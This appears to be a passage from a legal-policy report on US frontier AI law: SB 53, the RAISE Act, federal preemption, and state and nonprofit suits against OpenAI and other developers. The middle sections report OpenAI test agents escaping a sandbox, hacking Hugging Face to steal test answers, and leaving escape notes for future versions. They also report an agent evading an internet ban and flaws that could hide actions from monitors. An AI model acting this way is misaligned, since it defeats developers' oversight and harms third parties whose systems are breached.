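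Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's database and hurt nobody would probably not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer.

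The whistleblower rules bar developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer outside the safety team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed who qualified.

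A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The law provides for injunctions to protect whistleblowers, but not to keep a model off the market.

The developer Anthropic supported SB 53. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would have preferred a federal law but argued that AI development would advance before Washington agreed on one. OpenAI had concerns about the bill.

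### New York removes its ban on release

New York's legislature was more ambitious at first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model. It also prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek injunctions and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Both houses had passed the bill by June 2025.

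Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill on December 19, on condition that lawmakers amend it to bring it closer to California's law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

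The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with a near copy of SB 53. It removed the ban on risky releases, the duty to install safeguards and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction under the act. It also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Under the original text, developers could have to report a model that acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if this clearly showed an increased risk. Now they must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, as in California.

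| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent safety audits | Every year | None | None | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
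| Highest fine per violation | 30% of the computing cost of training | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Injunction against a dangerous release | Yes | No | Yes | No |

New York remains stricter than California in a few respects. It has a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, and it is creating an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. This requirement resembles a license, but the clause doesn't give the office power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest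 covered company's revenue.

### What disclosure can stop

Suppose a developer's tests suggest a 1 in 100 chance that its new model will help someone kill thousands of people. If the developer publishes a summary of the assessment, explains that its framework accepts risks of that size, and releases the model, it has complied with SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a judge to stop the release.

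If the framework promised to hold such a model back, however, releasing it would violate the law, because companies must follow their own frameworks. But the developer could rewrite the framework first and explain the change within 30 days, by which time the model might already be in use. The maximum fine of $1 million would hardly deter a company of this size, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

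This also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a prosecutor can more easily prove that a company exceeded a precise limit than that it failed to take "appropriate measures." According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

Even so, disclosure can give plaintiffs evidence they lacked in the earlier cases. The German judges in the collider case wanted a chain of causes that others could check, and a developer's own risk assessment may describe one. If a company tells the public that a model is safe while its tests show otherwise, the attorney general can sue over the false statement without proving how likely a catastrophe is. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other laws intact. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported on a suit filed against five AI companies in November 2026, which is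 based partly on SB 53.

The case for requiring only disclosure is that a mistake would do little harm. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets, defends that approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments. Illinois has now passed a similar disclosure law. AEI's argument is persuasive for dangers that appear gradually, because lawmakers can read the reports and tighten the rules, but disclosure offers little protection if the first serious failure is irreversible. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the approach, call SB 53 a first step and say California still has to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

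It is too early to tell how well the law works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual summaries of them don't begin until 2027. It is unclear whether the attorney general has sought any fines. Wiener said in February 2026 that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September, Newsom signed a law requiring independent audits of chatbots, but those audits concern child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

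### The federal attempt to override state laws

On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered "onerous". States with such laws would lose part of their federal broadband money. The Justice Department created the task force in January. According to a memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force would argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal.

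The order did not cancel any state law. As Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out, when Congress deregulated the airlines, it passed a statute that expressly barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services. No such statute exists for AI, so the task force has to persuade judges that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides the state laws.

The main court case so far concerned a different kind of law, a Colorado act against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI also argued that the act violated the First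 Amendment by forcing it to retrain its model and make disclosures, and that it regulated conduct outside Colorado. Companies could try these last two arguments against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced its act with a milder one.

The White House also asked Congress for a statute. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House's framework of March 20, 2026, said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Such a statute would threaten both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But the framework would let states keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws, including against AI developers. Florida relies on such a law in its case against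 OpenAI.

The argument for one national law is fairly strong here. A catastrophe would cross state borders, and developers gain nothing from meeting 50 definitions of the same incident. Industry estimates of the savings are less convincing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the trade group's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few reports from the largest developers would cost.

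Opponents of federal preemption reply that Congress has offered little to replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposes a proposal to block state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate on December 1, 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

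That three-year freeze comes from a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI, but it was stricter than SB 53 in other ways. Licensed auditors would have inspected large developers every six months, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

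In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan proposed to let state laws survive if they protect people better than the federal one. She has not published the full text. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, any other bill that overrides state AI laws, or the rival proposals to ban superintelligence.

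The July version of the bill would restrict states' ability to add to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because those laws deal largely with transparency and incident reporting. But a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one Newsom vetoed, does not clearly fall within any of the three areas. A state might still be free to pass such a ban, though developers would surely argue that it conflicts with the federal scheme.

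## Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

Nine states have sued OpenAI without waiting for such a law. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and in September it asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models unless an independent party approved them. Eight more states sued in October. They rely mainly on general consumer protection statutes, though some of the states also warn of human extinction. Unlike the collider's opponents, they can point to accidents that have already happened.

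### The escapes and the two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including one it had not yet released. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. They were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Thousands of agents had left the sandbox and hundreds had joined the attack, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

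On August 3 the attorneys general of 15 states, including Florida, wrote to Sam Altman (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They said the agents had been trying to steal the answers to their own test, and that OpenAI didn't know they had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Earlier warning signs included notes in which one agent apparently explained to future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's constraints. The attorneys general had not yet investigated, so they took most of this from press reports.

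The states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop prompting models to attempt advanced hacking in internal tests until it could show that it had such tests under control. That last demand was narrow and addressed what had gone wrong. It also had a drawback, because developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it.

OpenAI had already paused some of its work. Kahn describes a two-week halt to AI training in late July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) specifies that the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. By then, OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking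 ability in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and began to monitor far more of its training and testing. Staff were expected to pause any activity that set off a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

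About a month later, on September 20, another agent got around the restrictions. It was not allowed to use the internet for an information-search task, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. This was trivial compared with the July attack, but it happened after OpenAI had introduced the new controls. On September 25, the company disclosed the incident and said it had again stopped training its most capable models.

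OpenAI had admitted to dozens of older incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. That figure includes both hijacked websites and mere attempts to avoid a monitor, and most incidents examined so far are not known to have harmed anyone.

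In July OpenAI lost control of its agents, but it regained control once it knew about the attack. The agents seem to have been acting to get a good test score. The first step in an extinction scenario, an AI system leaving the place where its developer put it, has now happened. The scenario would also require models that can resist being shut down and that pursue a goal incompatible with human survival, and the incidents did not show either.

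### Florida's lawsuit

Florida's case began with a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors later reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. On June 1, 2026, Attorney General Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally in rural Highlands County. The ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) range from deceptive trade practices to public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although it had helped killers, encouraged suicide and made minors dependent on it.

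Uthmeier raises extinction in his claim that ChatGPT is a defective product. He argues that OpenAI and Altman knew of dangers including, "according to them", the extinction of humanity, and that these dangers outweigh any benefit. A judge who took this argument seriously would face the problem in Posner's formula, an enormous loss with no agreed probability. The argument also conflates the chatbot Floridians were using in June with the much more powerful systems that Altman and others generally mean when they warn of extinction. Uthmeier seems to have seen the difficulty, because he turns at once to the "more immediate" deaths and addiction.

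In the complaint, Uthmeier sought damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent injunctions against the misleading claims and the collection of young children's data. He did not ask for a halt to model development.

OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court. Tom's Hardware reported that Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back because the defendants had "clearly" failed to meet the requirements for federal jurisdiction. Uthmeier had anticipated such an attempt and disclaimed any federal claim in the complaint. He cited the federal law on children's online privacy only to show that OpenAI's practices were unfair under Florida law. Returning to state court helped him because the federal rules on standing that ended the Hawaii suit do not bind a Florida judge.

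### What the September motion asks for

On Monday, September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. Some headlines called it an emergency order, but Walker and Lotz corrected their own story on that point. According to WLRN, he wants the court to forbid OpenAI from:

- developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval;
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
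- collecting or processing data from Florida children under 13 without first giving notice of what it collects and how it uses it (Tom's Hardware adds consent, review and security procedures);
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn that it is unsafe, unreliable and inaccurate;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT as having human attributes;
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

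The last five restrictions follow fairly naturally from the June complaint. The first is new and far broader. California's SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Florida's wording covers "any" model, so it seems to include a small spam filter or a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI retrained to fix a safety fault. The first restriction also has no geographical limit, unlike the restrictions on minors and children's data.

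Uthmeier relies on the lower standard that Florida applies to the state, under which he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, so he will probably win. He would not have to prove that Florida will suffer any particular injury before trial. The reasoning, as in the California hazardous-waste case, is that the legislature has already decided that the forbidden conduct harms the public.

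He still has to show that developing a model without outside approval violates the consumer statute. He could argue deception, since the complaint already accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming adequate safety testing, and the July attack makes that accusation more credible. But the obvious remedy for a false claim is an order to stop making it, which would not require OpenAI to get outside approval.

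Unfairness fits better. Under the Florida test quoted in the complaint, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Nobody can avoid an escaped agent by not using ChatGPT. But the last part of the test requires the judge to weigh the benefits of AI development, even under the lower standard for states. The statute also covers only "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering or providing something. OpenAI could argue that this excludes a model still in training, because the company is not yet offering it to anyone. Florida's best reply is probably that training is how OpenAI makes the product it sells there.

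### OpenAI's warnings as evidence

Much of the motion relies on what people at OpenAI have said. Paul Christiano, a new member of its board, saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and thought the company was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "broader interventions are required". At the UN Security Council on September 23, Altman said OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Uthmeier also quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned.

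Uthmeier concluded that OpenAI wanted to be stopped. He told the judge that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction and "asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

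The comparison omits that Odysseus also had his crew plug their ears, so that nobody on the ship could give in. OpenAI's leaders have mostly asked for rules that bind every developer, while an injunction would bind only OpenAI. A company can consistently think that everyone should slow down and that slowing down alone would achieve little. Altman's remark at the United Nations is harder to defend this way, because he said what OpenAI itself should do, regardless of its competitors.

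These statements are still not admissions that OpenAI violated Florida law, and they may weaken the claim of deception. A deceptive practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. If OpenAI's leaders warn about catastrophe in essays and at the United Nations, the company can say that it hid nothing. Florida can answer that parents see advertisements calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers and do not read the chief scientist's essays. That is a strong argument against the advertisements but a weaker reason to stop OpenAI from training an unreleased model.

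### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said in response to the motion that the company had already paused training and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. He said the company wanted to work with Florida on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI has also denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the university shooting. When Florida first sued, OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged the people accused in two shootings to seek real-world support, KAFE reported.

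OpenAI's legal arguments are clearer in the private federal lawsuits over the same shooting. There it argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI again asked for dismissal in November, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. If Florida's courts agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, Uthmeier would lose his two product liability counts, including the one that mentions extinction. His consumer protection claims, on which the motion mainly depends, would survive because the statute covers services as well as goods.

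### Can a Florida judge govern work done elsewhere?

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and develops its models outside Florida. The consumer statute makes an injunction "effective throughout the state". This phrase makes clear that an order from one of Florida's court circuits applies in all the others, which may have been its purpose, rather than to keep injunctions from reaching beyond Florida.

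An injunction binds a person or company, and a court with power over a defendant can sometimes control what the defendant does elsewhere. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court in Texas could stop an American from misusing a watch brand in Mexico. The Florida court must therefore first have power over OpenAI for the claim in question. It probably does for harm to ChatGPT users in Florida, because the company has millions of users there. But the complaint bases the court's power on activities directed at Florida, and training a model in another state fits that description much less clearly.

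The Constitution limits Florida as well. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker for conduct that was lawful in other states and had no effect on Alabama or its residents. Uthmeier could argue that OpenAI's conduct did affect Florida or its residents. An escaped agent can reach a computer in Miami as easily as one in San Francisco, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. His argument would be stronger if he could show that some of those organizations were in Florida.

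A rule about sales would be easier to defend. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Florida could similarly ask the judge to forbid OpenAI from offering a model in Florida unless an independent body had approved its training. OpenAI might then seek approval for every model to avoid losing a large market. But it could also withdraw from Florida, which would leave the model as dangerous to Floridians as before.

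A Florida judge could enforce a temporary order by fining OpenAI for contempt and collecting from its business in the state, but courts in other states generally have no duty to enforce such an order. Even an effective order would not stop OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI might also object under the First Amendment, an issue that the nonprofits' suit against five developers raises more directly.

### The pause that ended three days later

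At the end of September, OpenAI could argue that the court had nothing urgent to stop. It had announced its pause on September 25, three days before Florida moved for an injunction, so the pause was not a response to the motion. A judge would normally give such a pause more weight than a promise made after the motion.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, three days after Uthmeier filed his motion, but did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began on September 20, the day of the escape.

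OpenAI had used those days to have teams of agents try to break out of its own systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This was a serious test, and the company had promised one when it disclosed the escape. But OpenAI chose the test, judged the results and decided when to restart. It had also judged its August controls good enough to resume training, and an agent got past them a few weeks later.

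By early December 2026, news outlets had reported neither a ruling on Florida's motion nor a hearing date. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that the requests for an injunction came up on December 1 in the criminal case over the shooting, where the defense wants the evidence Florida has gathered against OpenAI. This is awkward for the state because it is seeking the death penalty for a man whose lawyers may use its own claims about ChatGPT to argue for a lighter sentence.

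### Who would approve a model?

Accounts of the motion do not specify who would approve OpenAI's models or what standard they would apply. A judge would need to answer both questions to write a workable order.

Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, have some of the necessary experience. They worked with OpenAI on an outside assessment of how its models behaved in the Hugging Face incident, according to a July 29 update to the company's first statement on the attack (OpenAI, 2026). In a separate pilot review, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings in October. Their work shows that outsiders can find problems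 the company has missed, but it does not give them authority to approve a model, and Florida might doubt the independence of reviewers who depend on OpenAI for access.

The standard is harder to define, because "an extremely strong case" for human control, in Altman's words, could mean a 1 percent chance of failure or one in a million. If an approver demanded certainty, as in the Philippine case over Golden Rice, no model could pass. An approver that only checked whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures might have approved the controls that failed in September. If the order lasted until the end of the trial, OpenAI could lose years of work, compared with the 11 days it chose to lose.

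A narrower order would avoid much of this. The judge could require OpenAI to keep the monitoring it announced in August, let outside experts verify its fixes before the next large training run, and have them report to the court. Like the order in the frost bacteria case, this would set conditions the defendant had to meet before proceeding. Florida would still have to connect the order to a violation of its consumer statute. The order might also disappoint anyone worried about extinction, because a secure sandbox does not make the model inside it safe to release.

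### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own state courts. All but Arizona and West Virginia had signed the August letter. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although the Trump administration wants to keep AI regulation light. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

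The suits mostly concern children, false assurances of safety and harm to vulnerable users. But Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes several attorneys general who also warned of a larger danger. Montana's Austin Knudsen wrote that recent developments made the risk of human extinction credible and "closer than anyone previously thought". West Virginia's JB McCuskey listed "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the irreparable harms the public has already suffered. If a court accepted that a threat can be a present injury, plaintiffs would no longer have to show that the disaster was near. The appeals judges in the collider case rejected a similar argument, holding that fear of a future harm is not an injury. A state suing under its own consumer law probably doesn't need to make this argument.

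The states ask for different remedies. Arkansas wants to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. This is broader than the August letter's demand, which covered only hacking tests. Unless Arkansas exempts safety tests, OpenAI would have trouble showing that its safeguards were adequate.

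The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can prove that the models are aligned with human values. News reports attribute this demand to the eight states as a group without identifying which complaints contain it. The reports also differ on whether OpenAI would have to "ensure" alignment (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026), "show" it (The Free Press Journal) or "explicitly guarantee" it (The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety*).

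The order could amount to a condition or a ban, depending on whether it requires OpenAI to *show* or to *guarantee* that its models are safe. OpenAI could try to show this with test results and expert testimony, and a judge could decide whether the evidence was good enough. But nobody can currently guarantee how a model will behave in every situation, let alone how the models that it helps to build will behave. Either wording would reverse the burden that the German judges placed on the collider's opponent, because OpenAI would have to prove safety before the states had explained how a disaster would happen. There is a case for this, because the developer has the models and nearly all the evidence, but a court would normally expect the states to prove a violation first.

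The condition is vague. OpenAI describes alignment as making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. A model could meet that definition by obeying a developer with terrible intentions, which is not what the states mean by human values, and people disagree about what those values are. The other half of the demand, which concerns models improving themselves, is also vague. OpenAI already uses its models to test the security of the environments in which it trains new ones, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. A judge would have to decide how much of this help counts as a model improving itself.

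OpenAI answered the eight states much as it had answered Florida, saying it had industry-leading protections for young users and wanted rules for all developers. It is unclear whether any of the eight has asked for a temporary injunction. Without one, they could limit model development only by winning at trial or settling. A settlement could avoid the dispute over state borders, because OpenAI can agree to nationwide terms that a single state's court might be unable to impose. Florida may be the hardest state to satisfy. It was one of only two states to reject an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

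## The nonprofits' suit to freeze five AI developers

OpenAI answered Florida's September motion by asking for policies that apply to the whole industry. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued five of the leading developers together. In *Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. v. Anthropic et al.*, they asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, owned by Elon Musk's rocket company, from building systems more capable than those they already have.

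Irreplaceable Education Fund sued with Public Citizen, a consumer group, Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order with two parts:

- No defendant may develop or deploy AI systems more capable than its own best systems on the day of the filing.
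- No defendant may let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

Under the proposed freeze, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could stay on the market as they are. The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which doesn't give private plaintiffs damages, so an injunction is the main remedy available to them. A judge would decide the case without a jury, so OpenAI's concern in the Musk trial about frightened jurors wouldn't apply.

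### How one law borrows from others

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
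5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No California statute specifically forbids recursive self-improvement or the development of superintelligence. In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Platkin nevertheless called it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are "unsafe in any respect". That claim is wrong as worded, because carmakers and drug companies routinely sell products they know are unsafe in some respect. Legality generally depends on whether a risk is unreasonable, so the nonprofits need a legal rule under which these risks are unreasonable.

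California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets the nonprofits rely on a rule from another law. The UCL covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, which can be almost any civil or criminal statute. If the plaintiff proves the violation, the court can forbid the practice, even if the other law gives private citizens no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue a grocery chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although only prosecutors could enforce the criminal statute.

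The nonprofits make a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), based mainly on public nuisance law. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, describes it as an argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property, and a nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people. By suing under the UCL, the nonprofits can argue that they need to meet only that law's standing rule and don't have to show the special injury that nuisance law normally requires of private plaintiffs. The companies will surely argue that this gets around the Civil Code.

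The nonprofits also rely on California's policy of protecting computers from unauthorized access. The state's main computer-crime statute punishes anyone who knowingly gets into a system without permission. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers in July, but the legal duty falls on OpenAI, which did not know about the access at the time. That makes it hard to show that the company acted knowingly.

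A recent California law closes part of this gap. As Athrappully (2026) reported for *The Epoch Times*, the nonprofits cite the law, which stops an AI developer from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without such a law, the companies with the least control over their agents would have the best defense. But the plaintiff still has to prove what the borrowed statute requires, including knowledge, and the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The law also concerns harm to the plaintiff, and no agent is reported to have broken into any of the four nonprofits.

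The last law the nonprofits borrow is SB 53, the 2025 statute on disclosing catastrophic risks. They argue that the companies violate its underlying policy of safe development, an argument that fits the word "unfair" better than "unlawful". California's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means. Some require a practice to violate a public policy found in a specific law, while others weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness. SB 53 states a policy in favor of safety, but legislators chose to pursue it by making companies publish their plans, and companies that comply can say they did what the legislature asked.

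The companies will probably also argue that California has already decided against a halt, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that would have let a judge block a dangerous model. The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) and held that plaintiffs cannot use the UCL against conduct the legislature has permitted, but that the legislature does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 doesn't expressly permit anyone to build superintelligence, and a vetoed bill is not a law. The nonprofits seem to have the stronger argument here, although a judge may still treat the veto as a reason for caution.

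### What the executives' warnings prove

Much of the complaint consists of statements by the defendants' own leaders. The nonprofits repeat Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, which the privacy plaintiffs had also quoted, and add Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also quote Musk, who told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News published.

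Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. But a plaintiff can use a defendant's own statements against it, and a chief executive can usually speak for the company, so Amodei's estimate should be usable against Anthropic. Altman isn't a defendant, and he made his remark several months before OpenAI was founded, so he was not speaking for the company. Bot Mutiny notes that the complaint takes Altman's words from a 2024 article by a Stanford research institute and Amodei's from a Yahoo News story, so the nonprofits will also need better proof that the two men said them.

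These statements are most useful as evidence that the companies knew about the danger, which can matter a great deal in a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. A company will also find it harder to dismiss the risk in court as science fiction if its chief executive has described it in interviews.

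They are much weaker evidence of the size of the risk. Everyone in the paint case could point to poisoned children, whereas Amodei's 25 percent is a judgment about events that have not happened. He gave no date in the words quoted, and "really, really badly" could include outcomes well short of extinction, such as a dictatorship or mass unemployment. He also put the chance that things go well at 75 percent. His estimate concerns AI as a whole rather than Anthropic's next model, which is one reason suing five developers together helps the nonprofits.

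Anthropic's stock-market filing may be more useful to the nonprofits than any interview. According to Athrappully, the company warned on November 10, two days before the suit, that an AI catastrophe might do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover. Executives can exaggerate on a podcast to make their product sound powerful, but investors can sue a company over what it tells the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the threat of such suits also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, and the warning concerns how bad a catastrophe would be rather than how likely it is.

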